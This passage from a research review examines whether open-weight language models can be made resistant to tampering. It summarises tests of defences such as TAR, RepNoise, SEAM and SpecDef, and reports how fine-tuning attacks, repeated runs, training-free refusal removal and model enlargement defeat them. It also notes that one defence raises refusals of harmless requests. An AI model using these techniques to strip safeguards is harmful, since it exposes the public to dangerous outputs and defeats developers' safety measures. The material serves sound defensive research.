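These results support the first reading of "cannot be prevented", that testers have altered every model they tried. But the sample is less varied than one might expect from 21 models. Eight are base models, which have few refusals to lose, and five are versions of a single Llama model. That leaves eight ordinary chat models from three developers, none of them released after 2025. The models in the main test are also small. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has roughly fifteen times as many weights as the largest of them, so it is an overstatement to call them "leading" models, as the University of Waterloo does in its press release about the study, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

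Other evidence makes up for some of this. The 2023 attack by Lermen and colleagues also worked on a 70-billion-weight model, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. It would be surprising if a large open-weight chat model with ordinary refusal training resisted such attacks.

### Ten defences and what they cost

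The five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct provide some evidence for judging the second reading, that every published defence fails against a determined attacker. An earlier version of the paper, which used weaker attacks, suggested that a defence called Triplet might be the most robust of the five. In the final version, which used stronger attacks, Triplet's average score after malicious attacks was 0.85, the same as the undefended model's. Triplet did help against harmless fine-tuning, lowering the average score from 0.35 to 0.26. Samuel Simko, the lead designer of Triplet, is on the TamperBench team, which makes the unfavourable result more believable.

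TAR did better on harmfulness, with a worst score 0.12 below that of the undefended model. But TAR had greatly reduced the model's ability even before any attack, from about 45% on MMLU-Pro to 18%. Part of the loss came from the model often failing to give its answer as a letter, but the score rose only to 24% when the team graded the content of the answers. "Preserving ability" means little for a model this weak, and few people would want to use it with or without its refusals.

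Published weights come from only one attempt at each defence, so Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves, mostly with the settings that the original papers recommend. They applied each one to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which produced another 21 models. Two of the seven, TAR and Triplet, were also among the five published versions, so the study covers ten defences in all.

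| Defence | Intended effect | Average score after malicious attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Booster | A step of harmful training improves the model's harmful answers less | Within 0.04 of the undefended model* |
| Triplet | The model represents all harmful requests alike, so it can't answer them in detail | Within 0.04* |
| RSN-Tune | Refusals sit in parts of the network that other tasks don't use | Within 0.04* |
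| SDD | Harmful training also damages the model's general ability | Within 0.04* |
| TAR | Refusals survive simulated attacks | 0.79 instead of 0.85 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no effect on the other two |
| CTRL | Training on cleaner, more predictable text makes safe answers harder to dislodge | At least 0.70 on the Llama models |
| T-Vaccine | Refusals survive disturbances inside the model | At least 0.70 on the Llama models |

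*On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced capabilities the most. They cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, which is no better than guessing. Booster with its default settings lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score by 14 points.

Some of these failures are weak evidence against the defences. Triplet's designers meant it to stop attacks through prompts and internal activity, and RSN-Tune's designers meant it to prevent accidental damage. The team found no benefit from RSN-Tune even with the original code. Ordinary training on the same data as CTRL damaged the Llama model's MMLU-Pro score just as badly, so the CTRL method itself may not be the cause. The result for Booster is stronger evidence, because the team first confirmed that their version worked under a light attack on Llama-2-7B, where it reduced the StrongREJECT score from 0.18 to 0.03.

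#### Attackers who keep training

A separate study, *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), tested defences against long attacks. It applied six defences, including Booster and SDD, to four open-weight models, then trained each defended model on harmful examples for 3,375 steps at each of three training speeds. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start.

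The average rise was 0.372, though the count includes rises as small as 0.022. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest speed, all six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. These scores come from different requests and a different grader, so they can't be compared with TamperBench's. In most runs, harmfulness climbed during the first third of training, at about the same point as in the undefended model.

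Zloczower and colleagues attribute this to the order of events. A defender has to assume something about the attack, such as how far it will move the weights or how many steps it will take, and then publish the model. The attacker chooses afterwards and can go further than the defender assumed. The same problem affects testing, since a test that measures at only one stopping point may stop just before the defence fails. *TamperTest*, another framework from 2026, addresses this by tracking a model's safety and ability throughout the fine-tuning run.

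One combination of model and defence withstood the attacks. The VAA defence kept the score of Zephyr-7B, a small chat model, at or below 0.069 throughout, but it also lowered the model's average on four tests of general ability from 66% to 43% before any attack. On Qwen3-8B, the attack at the highest speed partly overcame VAA, and the model's ability fell from 46% to 26% in the process. For a developer who only wants to deny attackers a useful model, the Qwen3-8B result is a partial success.

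Together, the two studies tested fourteen defences, most of them developed by other researchers, and none gave strong protection across several models without a serious loss of ability. The attackers weren't especially determined either. TamperBench made forty attempts of at most 1,024 steps each, and neither study designed an attack around a particular defence's weak point. The second reading is close to established for defences that try to keep a small model refusing harmful requests. Saad Hossain is more cautious in the University of Waterloo press release, saying that today's defences "don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee" that a published model stays safe.

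"Every published defence" is still too broad, because dozens exist and TamperBench's main results leave out a family of them, those that try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that a model built this way resisted 10,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning. StrongREJECT would be a poor test of such a model because the answers to its requests are easy to find online. The model could comply with every request and still be unable to explain how to make a pathogen.

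### A weaker attack, and who can enforce it

The designers of several failed defences had assumed a weaker attacker, so Hossain and colleagues also ran a weaker version of the LoRA attack, with at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. They tuned two defences, Booster and a simplified form of TAR, to resist this version, then searched again for the best attack on each tuned model.

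Under these conditions, tuned Booster cut Qwen3-8B's StrongREJECT score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, which means the model refused nearly everything it should. The effect varied widely between models. On the Llama-3-8B base model, Booster lowered the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. The simplified TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.39 to 0.22. In five of six cases, tuning also reduced the drop in MMLU-Pro score that the defence caused. With Booster, for example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's drop shrank from 14 points to 8.

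None of this helps the developer of an open-weight model, because an attacker with the weights has no reason to stop at 64 steps or use mostly harmless data. The same tuned models scored at least 0.82 after the full-strength attack.

A company that runs fine-tuning on its own machines, however, can limit attackers to the weaker attack. It can cap the number of steps, screen out much of the harmful data, and have customers start from a defended copy of the model. The cap would have to cover all of a customer's jobs on the same model, or a second job could continue where the first one stopped. Screening would have to keep the harmful share low, which is easier than catching every harmful example.

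Honest customers would be worse off, because some need far more than 64 steps and all of them would start from a slightly less capable model. A provider could offer longer jobs to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. It would also need to run its own tests before relying on Booster, because the weakened attack used ordinary LoRA training, and jailbreak-tuning was the stronger method against hosted models in 2025.

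## Tamper-resistant training and the repeat tests of it

Several of the defences that failed in TamperBench had looked good in their designers' own tests. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) shows how this can happen, because several outside groups have tested it. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues introduced the method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The paper concluded that protecting a model whose weights are public was a tractable problem, at a time when some researchers thought it impossible.

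### How TAR works

TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, which can be easy to remove. To restrict knowledge about biological weapons, for example, the developer first trains the model so that its internal activity on such texts looks random. TAR then repeats a loop, 750 times in the main experiments:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
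2. Measure how harmful the attacked copy has become.
3. Calculate a small change to the original weights that would have left the attacked copy less harmful.
4. Calculate another small change that keeps the original model good at harmless tasks.
5. Apply both changes to the original weights and discard the copy.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × E[harm(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × loss of ability(θ)

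Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after an attack, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. The second term grows when the model gets worse at predicting harmless text, or when its internal activity on that text drifts from the starting model's. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. Ordinary refusal training is designed to reduce harm(θ), the harmfulness of the model as released, without accounting for later attacks.

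The third step is the difficult one. The attacked weights equal the original weights plus a shift, attack(θ) = θ + Δ(θ), whose size and direction depend on θ. Tracing that dependence back through 64 training steps may not be feasible for a large model. TAR therefore treats the shift as a constant and applies the correction calculated for the attacked copy directly to the original. This makes the computation manageable, but it ignores how changing the original weights also changes the shift.

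The defense's success also depends on how it measures the attacker's progress during training. An older method tried to maximize the attacker's training error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the attacker's first few steps, but the attacker then recovered. TAR instead trains the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next token of a hazardous text. This eventually held the attacker back at every step of the simulated attacks.

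Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result with multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, on which guessing scores 25%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% without a defence. With TAR, it scored 28.1% before any attack and 35.2% on average after 26 different fine-tuning attacks. With the best competing defence, it averaged 61.3% after the same attacks. TAR also lowered the model's general-knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%.

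These results are about hazardous knowledge. TAR did little to stop attacks from removing refusals, even in its designers' tests. Attacked models trained with TAR still complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the undefended model.

### RepNoise and SEAM

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) describe RepNoise, which trains a model to predict harmless text well and harmful answers badly, while also making its internal activity on harmful text resemble random noise. The method doesn't simulate attacks. They reasoned that removing harmful information from the model would make it harder for an attacker to recover.

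Rosati and colleagues tested their defense, RepNoise, by attacking Llama-2-7B-Chat with 1,000 and with 10,000 harmful examples, at three learning rates. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74 after the attacks, and the defended model between 0.08 and 0.13. RepNoise barely reduced the model's general ability. They also reported that stronger attacks, or attacks using a different collection of harmful questions, could still defeat it.

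"Self-destructive" methods allow the attack to proceed but try to make it ruin the model. The main example is SEAM, by Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases the model's error fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Write a for the gradient on harmful examples, b for the gradient on harmless ones and η for the size of a training step. One step of a harmful fine-tuning attack then changes the model's error on harmless text by approximately

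−η × |a| × |b| × cos(angle between a and b)

SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients point in opposite directions. The cosine is then close to −1 and the expression is positive, so each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM also makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers initially, so the attacker must take more of these damaging steps.

Wang and colleagues call this a "no-win situation" for the attacker. In their standard test, with 250 training steps, weak attacks left the defended Llama-2-7B largely harmless. The strongest lowered its average score on four ability tests from about 51% to below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of them. The defended model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as the original.

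Wang and colleagues also ran a test that is more relevant to fine-tuning providers, whose customers might hide harmful examples among ordinary ones. When a fifth of the training data was harmful, the undefended model's harmfulness score rose to 76.6%, while SEAM's reached 9.5% and it kept its abilities. The attack was fairly mild, and Wang and colleagues say that others should still test attacks designed to learn a harmful task while protecting the model's abilities.

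### What the repeat tests changed

Researchers at Princeton and Google tested the published RepNoise and TAR models again. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, kept to the kinds of attack that the designers said they had defended against, and in the first tests they even used the designers' own code. (This is the same Xiangyu Qi who led the studies of OpenAI's service and of shallow refusals.)

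| What changed | RepNoise | TAR (biosecurity) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five runs of the same attack, with chance allowed to vary | At two of three training speeds, the worst run was about as harmful as the undefended model | For all three attacks, the best run scored above 60% |
| Standard training software in place of the designers' | As vulnerable as the undefended model | Attacks generally succeeded more reliably |
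| Fine-tuning on harmless data only | Largely regained its harmful answers | Largely regained its biosecurity score |
| A different question format, with no attack at all | Not part of this test | An earlier version scored above 45%, where the standard format gave about 25% |

The first row is the most striking because the attack was the same as in the original tests. The TAR paper had reported that two of these three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score only to about 45%. Qi and colleagues got similar results in some of their runs, so the original figures were accurate. But the results varied a lot from run to run, and an attacker can keep the best one. The RepNoise code always used the training examples in the same order, which hid this variation. *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, an MIT thesis (Zhang,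 2025), found the same inconsistency in TAR, though TAR did better than no safeguard.

An unreliable attack is still dangerous because an attacker can repeat it. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack that works only 40% of the time has a 92% chance of working at least once in five tries.

An average can also hide a weakness when most of the attacks it covers are similar. TAR's designers originally averaged its biosecurity results over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of one method on one dataset. Only two used LoRA, and the designers themselves reported that those two largely broke the defence. An attacker might well start with LoRA because it takes little compute.

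Qi and colleagues also examined why TAR had stopped some attacks. In the failed runs, the attacker's training error rose sharply in the first few steps, probably because very large changes to the weights had damaged the model. An attack with a more stable start nearly always recovered most of the biosecurity score. This looks very much like the problem that Tamirisa and colleagues had found in the older method and tried to avoid. Their simulated attacks lasted only 64 steps and used a limited range of methods, so TAR may have trained the model to resist those attacks and few others.

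The results with harmless data cast doubt on the theory behind both defences. If a model had lost its knowledge of biological weapons, training it on text that contains none of that knowledge shouldn't bring it back. Yet for RepNoise, training on a hundred harmless examples restored much of the harmful behaviour. Qi and colleagues therefore advise researchers to be careful with terms like "unlearning", since the model may have kept the information and lost only the tendency to use it.

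*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) goes further and argues that even truly removing harmful information from a model would not guarantee tamper resistance. The amount of harmful information describes the model's current state, but how quickly the model changes under attack depends on how its predictions respond to small changes in its weights. Two models with the same information can respond very differently.

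#### How to claim durability

Qi and colleagues compare defences to safes. One common safe rating certifies only that the safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. They argue that the designers of a defence should likewise state which changes to the model it is meant to survive, search thoroughly for attacks within those limits, and repeat each attack with different random choices. They should also report the worst result as well as the average, and try attacks built specifically for that defence.

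Such a rating depends partly on how long the attack runs. Zloczower and colleagues borrow a rule from older research on attacks against machine learning, which is to double the length of the attack and check that it does no better. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

### Thousands of examples or hundreds of steps?

The repeat tests fit the pattern that Casper and colleagues describe in their 2026 review. Developers often report that their methods resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers find resistance to several hundred training steps at best. Many methods fail within dozens of steps. Those that last longer tend to considerably reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency, as VAA did when it withstood a long attack on Zephyr-7B.

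The gap is hard to measure because examples and steps are different units, and the number of examples per step varies. SEAM's standard test used four per step (1,000 examples in 250 steps), while some of TAR's test attacks used 64. Three hundred steps could therefore mean 1,200 examples or 19,200, and the second figure is well within the range that designers report. The review is good evidence that outsiders find less resistance than designers do, but the numbers don't show how much less.

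Selection probably explains part of the gap, because designers improve a method until it passes their tests and then publish it. Tamirisa and colleagues openly reported adding some attacks to their tests after those attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR. This is a sensible way to develop a defence, but it means that the final tests contain many attacks the designers have already dealt with, so a new attack from outside is a harder test.

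### Changes that need no training

In all these tests, the attacker trains the model. Someone with the weights can also attack it in other ways, and in 2026 two groups tried such attacks on defences built against fine-tuning.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, start from the fact that an attacker often doesn't need to teach a model anything, only to stop it refusing. They applied TAR and SEAM to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then used a known technique that involves no fine-tuning to weaken the part of the model's internal activity linked to refusal. The table gives the share of harmful requests the model answered before and after this change, on three standard sets of requests.

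| Set of requests | No defence | SEAM | TAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection. Its trap works only if the attacker trains the model on harmful data, which nobody did here. The altered SEAM model scored 61.5% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 63.0% before, so the trap hadn't destroyed the model's abilities. A second technique, which writes the start of the model's reply, had much less effect on models of this size.

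TAR did better, but the TAR model already answered 29% of HarmBench requests before any attack, and it scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model. A second table in the same paper gives higher results for what should be the same attack on TAR, with 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench.

The rates for all the models somewhat favor the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the change and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. But the attack doesn't depend on a large search. When they picked the ten most promising versions in advance, these achieved 85% of the full rate on average.

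*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* supports the main finding. It tested three open-weight models, including a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, and found that methods that require no training substantially increased harmful replies. It recommends that developers test changes to prompts, internal activity and weights before release.

These attacks matter less for hosted models, because customers can't access the model's internal activity. A defence that fails in the table above could therefore still be of some use to a provider if it holds up against fine-tuning. SEAM may not hold up. When Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned their own SEAM model, it answered 73.4% of harmful requests, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model.

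#### Attempts at a remedy

Kuo and colleagues propose adding the new attack to the defender's training. Their method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), weakens the model's refusal activity during training, then adjusts the original weights so that the altered model gives less useful answers to harmful requests. TAR takes the same approach but simulates a different attack.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ART reduced the success rate of the attack without training from 99% to 65%, but did not protect against fine-tuning. Combining ART with TAR gave the best overall result, with success rates of 67% for the attack without training and 43% for fine-tuning. A developer could hardly call a model safe if it answers two-thirds of harmful requests after a change that requires no training. ART can also make a model refuse too much. On a small Gemma model with no other defence, it raised refusals of harmless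 requests from 0% to 11%.

*Fool's Gold* (2026) tries a defence based on deception. An attacker can still remove the model's refusals, but the model is trained so that its harmful answers then contain fatal errors. Seven of the eight defended models met the targets the researchers had set in advance. After an attack, between 51% and 90% of those seven models' answers to new harmful requests had a fatal flaw. The graders found no fatal flaw in the rest, which made up as much as about half of a model's answers. The errors could frustrate someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one, and who would otherwise be among the people a model helps most. An expert might notice the errors, or correct them by training the model further.

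### What a higher cost is worth

Defenders can reply that this is the wrong standard. Rosati and colleagues required only that an attack take more training than the attacker can afford, not that it be impossible. A defence that stopped everyone except specialists would still prevent some harm. Qi and colleagues partly agree, writing that current defences may raise costs in some cases and that protection against accidental damage is useful even if it fails against an attacker.

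The argument is sound, but its strength depends on how much the defence adds to an attacker's costs, and the published tests suggest it adds little. In the repeat tests, five runs of an existing attack were enough to get past TAR or RepNoise. If one run in five succeeds, an attacker needs five runs on average. At $30 a run, in line with Casper and colleagues' estimate for a long attack, the four extra runs would add about $120. Against SEAM, an attacker can skip the training altogether.

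Besides paying for computing time, an attacker has to find an attack that works, which took experienced researchers at least some effort. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need for suitable training data would hinder attackers. None of these studies measured how many hours a person of ordinary skill would need, though for most potential criminals that time is probably a bigger obstacle than the price of a few training runs.

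For open-weight models, however, only one person has to overcome the defence, because that person can publish the altered weights for everyone else to download for free. The relevant measure is therefore how difficult the attack is for the most capable person willing to share the result. Defences would help more against dangerous uses that need private training data, or where few capable people would want to publish what they had made.

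A fine-tuning provider is in a better position, because every failed attempt takes place on its own machines. Suppose it has a 30% chance of noticing any one attempt, independently of the others. An attacker who needs one attempt goes unnoticed 70% of the time, but one who needs five goes unnoticed only 17% of the time. Even an unreliable defence could therefore be well worth having for a provider, if it doesn't make the model much worse for honest customers. Nobody has yet shown this for TAR, which reduces the model's ability in a way that would make it hard to sell.

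Experiments can only put an upper limit on the resources an attack needs. Each successful attack shows that the testers' resources were enough, but someone may later find an attack that needs fewer. A developer would need a proof to promise that every attacker in some class must use at least a certain amount.

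## A mathematical limit on making models slow to retrain

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, looked for a defence with a mathematical guarantee. They built a method that leaves a model's answers unchanged but makes it extremely hard to retrain. They also proved that an attacker who understands this method, or any in a wider class of similar methods, can undo it by making the model a few times larger. This is the main theoretical support for the third reading of "cannot be prevented", that no defence of a given kind can succeed.

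### Why curvature slows training

Training tries to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the training examples. The basic method, gradient descent, moves the weights against the gradient at each step:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The largest safe value of η, the learning rate, depends on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. A step that leads downhill in a wide valley can overshoot the bottom of a narrow one and land higher up on the far side, and the next step may land higher still. The constant L is an upper limit on the curvature, so when the weights move a distance d, the gradient changes by at most L × d. A learning rate of 1/L is safe, but above 2/L training can diverge, which means the loss grows and the model is ruined.

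Steep curvature in one direction slows progress in every other direction, because they all share one learning rate. In a valley with curvature L across it and 1 along it, each step at a learning rate of 1/L covers only 1/L of the distance left along the valley. Getting halfway to the lowest point takes 69 steps if L is 100, and about 6,900 if L is 10,000.

Better methods use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Among methods that rely on gradients alone, the best possible guarantee comes from the mathematician Yurii Nesterov, and it applies when the loss is shaped like a bowl. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. To get within ε of the lowest loss, it is enough to take

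√(2 × L × D² / ε) − 1

steps. With D = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 140 steps when L is 100 and about 14,140 when L is a million. Raising L by a factor of 10,000 therefore multiplies the steps by about 100, even in this best case. Plain gradient descent on an irregular landscape has a guarantee that grows with the square of L, so the same increase multiplies it by 100 million.

These formulas give a number of steps that is always enough. On the hardest bowl-shaped losses, no gradient method can do much better, but a particular model may need far fewer steps. Raising L therefore means the attacker is no longer guaranteed to succeed quickly, though the attack may still be fast.

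A defender could also try to increase D by moving the model further from the weights that the attacker wants. Rosati and colleagues report that this hasn't worked, because a pretrained model already lies close to good weights for most tasks. The defender could instead leave the model in a dip that gradient descent can't climb out of, but such dips are rare in large networks, hard to find, and easy to escape with a little random noise. The remaining option is to change the curvature.

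### SpecDef, a lock on training

The largest singular value of a weight matrix is the most that the matrix stretches any input. Rosati and colleagues prove that this value sets a lower bound on the largest curvature in the network. The bound also depends on how the neighbouring parts of the network align with the matrix, and can fall to zero if they align badly. In a toy attention network, raising one matrix's largest singular value from 1 to 1,000 raised the largest curvature from about 2.5 to about 1,400 on average.

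SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, uses this to lock a model before release. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a factor α, and adds a layer next to each matrix that shrinks the result by the same factor. For example, suppose a model computes y = 3x. With α = 10,000, this becomes y = 0.0001 × 30,000 × x, which gives the same answers. But when x = 1, adding 0.001 to the original weight of 3 changes the answer by 0.001, while adding 0.001 to the new weight of 0.0001 changes it by 30. Training therefore has to take far smaller steps to stay stable.

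In a real model, those steps can become too small to have any effect. Many language models learn nothing at learning rates below about one millionth, and SpecDef aims to push the largest safe rate below that level. If it succeeds, the attacker must choose between a rate that does nothing and one that wrecks the model. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, a 2025 workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, presented an early version of this method.

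The 2026 paper tests it on Llama-3.1-8B and on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion weights. One attack was meant to restore hazardous biological knowledge that another method had removed from a version of Llama. The others trained the models to answer harmful requests. An attack succeeded if the model's score on the relevant test passed 60%. The defence succeeded if training broke the model first, which the researchers defined as doubling its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. They did three runs at each of several learning rates.

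| Attack | Average steps to succeed without SpecDef | Runs that broke the model, α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 | α = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous biology, Llama-3.1-8B | 26 to 120 | At least 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B | 40 to 293 | At least 5 of 15 | At least 7 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Harmful requests, gpt-oss-20b | 193 to 580 | At least 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 | Not tested |

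With a large enough α, the lock held in every run, and the model usually broke within ten steps. In the same biology test, TAR lasted 66 steps on average at the highest learning rate. When the researchers tried to retrain a strongly locked image generator to imitate Van Gogh, it broke and produced only black images.

Even when α was a billion, the lock changed scores on four tests of general ability by at most one point. Applying it to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b takes less than 15 seconds.

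But too small an α can help the attacker. High curvature also makes gradients larger, which speeds up training as long as it stays stable. Rosati and colleagues added a weak version of SpecDef (α = 1,000) to the published RepNoise model. At the lowest learning rate, harmful fine-tuning then succeeded in about 40 steps. Without SpecDef, it had still not succeeded after about 2,600 steps.

An attacker might also use training methods that estimate the curvature and adjust for it. Of the three tested, Muon did best. It still reached the target at one learning rate when α was 1,000, but every run broke the model when α was 100,000.

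### What it costs to undo the lock

Rosati and colleagues did not try to hide SpecDef's changes, and they concede that someone who recognised the changes could reverse them. Their limiting theorem would still apply if a developer disguised the changes better.

Let M be the largest singular value of any of the network's n weight matrices. Under the theorem, an attacker can reduce this largest value to M^(1/k), the k-th root of M, by adding at most (k − 1) × n layers. The model gives the same answers but becomes about k times larger. The root appears because the attacker replaces one large factor with k smaller ones. If k numbers multiply to M, the largest of them is as small as possible when they all equal M^(1/k).

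| Size of the model compared with the locked one | Largest singular value if M = 10,000 | Largest singular value if M = 100 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same size (k = 1) | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 2 times | 100 | 10,000 |
| 4 times | 10 | 100 |
| 8 times | 3.2 | 10 |

If the defender's multiplier M is 10,000, the attacker can bring the largest value down to 10 by making the model four times larger. If the defender makes M ten thousand times bigger, the attacker needs a model eight times larger than the original to get back to 10, which is only double the previous size. In general, bringing the largest value down to r takes a model k = log M / log r times larger.

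The theorem is about singular values and doesn't by itself show how fast the enlarged model will train, so the researchers also tested training speed. On a Llama-3.1-8B model with one locked matrix, one extra layer was enough when α was 100,000, two when it was a million and three when it was a billion. With these layers added, the biology score passed 60% within 130 steps.

Locking every layer makes the attack take more memory and computing time, because moderately large factors in many layers multiply together. Rosati and colleagues did this to SmolLM2-360M, a very small chat model, and the lock increased its size from 360 million weights to 876 million. Undoing the lock required a model about four times larger than the locked one when α was 100,000, six times when α was a million and ten times when it was ten million. Memory use rose from 1.63 GB to as much as 9.30 GB, and the time per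 training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

If the fourfold figure held for an 8-billion-weight model, the attacker would have to train a model with nearly 80 billion weights. *Badllama 3* reports removing refusals from a 70-billion-weight model for under $2.50. Even if training the enlarged model cost a hundred times as much, the price would be under $250, which would deter few people. As with TAR and RepNoise, know-how is probably the bigger obstacle.

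In *Safeguarding open-weight genomic foundation models through weight locking*, a separate group, Karatzikos, Vasilopoulou and colleagues (2026), confirmed the general pattern in a model trained on DNA sequences. They found that the lock stopped ordinary fine-tuning, but that an informed attacker could recover ability on one task by using more compute.

### What the proof covers

A second theorem extends the result beyond SpecDef to any method that can raise a network's curvature without limit while leaving its answers practically unchanged. Curvature depends on the input data, the weights and the activation functions, which are simple non-linear functions between the weight matrices. The theorem assumes that the inputs have a maximum size, and that the activation functions and their first two derivatives can magnify values only by a limited amount. The data and the activation functions can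 therefore add only limited curvature, so any unlimited increase has to come from the weight matrices, where the attacker can reduce it again.

These assumptions are mild for ordinary language models. The formal proof is for a simple feed-forward network, in which each layer passes its output to the next. All the models in this report also use attention and normalisation layers, and extending the theorem to them rests on a shorter argument that these layers are also bounded. The theorem might not apply to an unusual architecture.

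Rosati and colleagues sometimes claim more than this, writing that "any open-weight safety method maximizing convergence time" for unsafe training is vulnerable to their attack. But their case against the other ways of slowing training, through distance or inescapable dips, relies on earlier studies rather than a proof. They also found that existing defences don't significantly change the singular values of the weights. Those defences seem to flatten the loss in the directions an attacker would take, which is nearly the opposite of what SpecDef does. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why RepNoise and TAR failed, and the evidence against them is still experimental.

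Zloczower and colleagues argue that a defender must commit to assumptions about the attack before release, and they found such assumptions in all fifteen defences they surveyed. Their argument is convincing and covers more of the defences people have proposed than the mathematical limit does. But it isn't a theorem, and someone could still invent a defence that it doesn't fit.

Some defences don't depend on making retraining slow. If a model never learned something dangerous, an attacker needs the right data as well as a way to train, and the theorem doesn't limit how hard that data can be to get. It also doesn't rule out cryptographic or hardware locks, which Rosati and colleagues suggest as possible ways to achieve real security. Functional encryption, for example, lets someone compute a particular result from encrypted data without seeing the data, and hardware attestation lets a machine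 prove what software it is running. Such locks would probably restrict access to the weights so much that the model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

The theorem also doesn't apply when a provider controls the fine-tuning, because the attack depends on changing the model's structure, which customers normally can't do. The provider has little use for making the model slow to retrain anyway, since it can refuse jobs or limit their length, and its customers are paying to train the model.

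A lock on training also does not prevent attacks that need no training, such as weakening the internal activity linked to refusal, and it does not stop someone from training a different model on the locked model's answers.

For open weights, the third reading is proved for defences that work by inflating curvature, provided the attacker knows about the defence and can afford to train a larger model. Against such an attacker, these defences can't provide strong resistance, meaning resistance that holds however much the attacker spends. They can still add to the attacker's cost, but only in proportion to the logarithm of M.

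### Accidents and attackers

Rosati and colleagues think slowing down training is useful for safety, because it can stop people from removing a model's refusals by accident. For security, where someone is deliberately trying to defeat the protection, they expect it to deter only attackers with little skill or money, and certainly not a state that is developing weapons.

The distinction is sensible, but SpecDef is a poor fit for the safety case because it blocks all training. It would prevent a developer who trains a model to summarise conversations from weakening its refusals, but only by making that training impossible. This would mostly harm honest developers, many of whom choose an open-weight model so that they can adapt it. SpecDef would better suit a developer who wants people to run a model but not change it, though one skilled person could still publish an unlocked copy.

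A lock that slowed only harmful training would be much more useful, and Rosati's group has since worked on one, described in *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety* (July 2026). Its guarantees depend on specified assumptions about the attack, according to another of the group's papers, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) tries to block the training signal from harmful examples directly. The paper acknowledges that small changes in the form of the data can get harmful examples past the block, and that these examples gradually damage it.

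### What a real guarantee would need

Two sets of weights can give identical answers and still train at very different speeds. SpecDef uses this fact for defense, but an attacker can use it too. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* reports one comparison in which a skill was removed from a small language model. Retraining the skill took 280 steps, but only 25 when the researchers first rewrote the weights in a way that changed none of the model's answers. A developer who measures resistance only on the released weights may therefore be measuring something that an attacker can change with almost no effort.

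The same paper defines a guarantee as a number of steps B that satisfies

B ≤ steps needed by the fastest attack in a stated family

If the family includes attackers who rewrite the weights before training, B has to hold for the fastest-training version they can reach. Proving this would require an upper limit on how much progress an attacker can make at every point in the training run, including after the model's internal features have started to change. The formulas based on L can't provide that limit, because they give a number of steps that is enough for an attacker to succeed, while B has to be a number below which every attacker fails. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still described mathematically verifiable security limits as promising in concept but not yet demonstrated on frontier models.

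## Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

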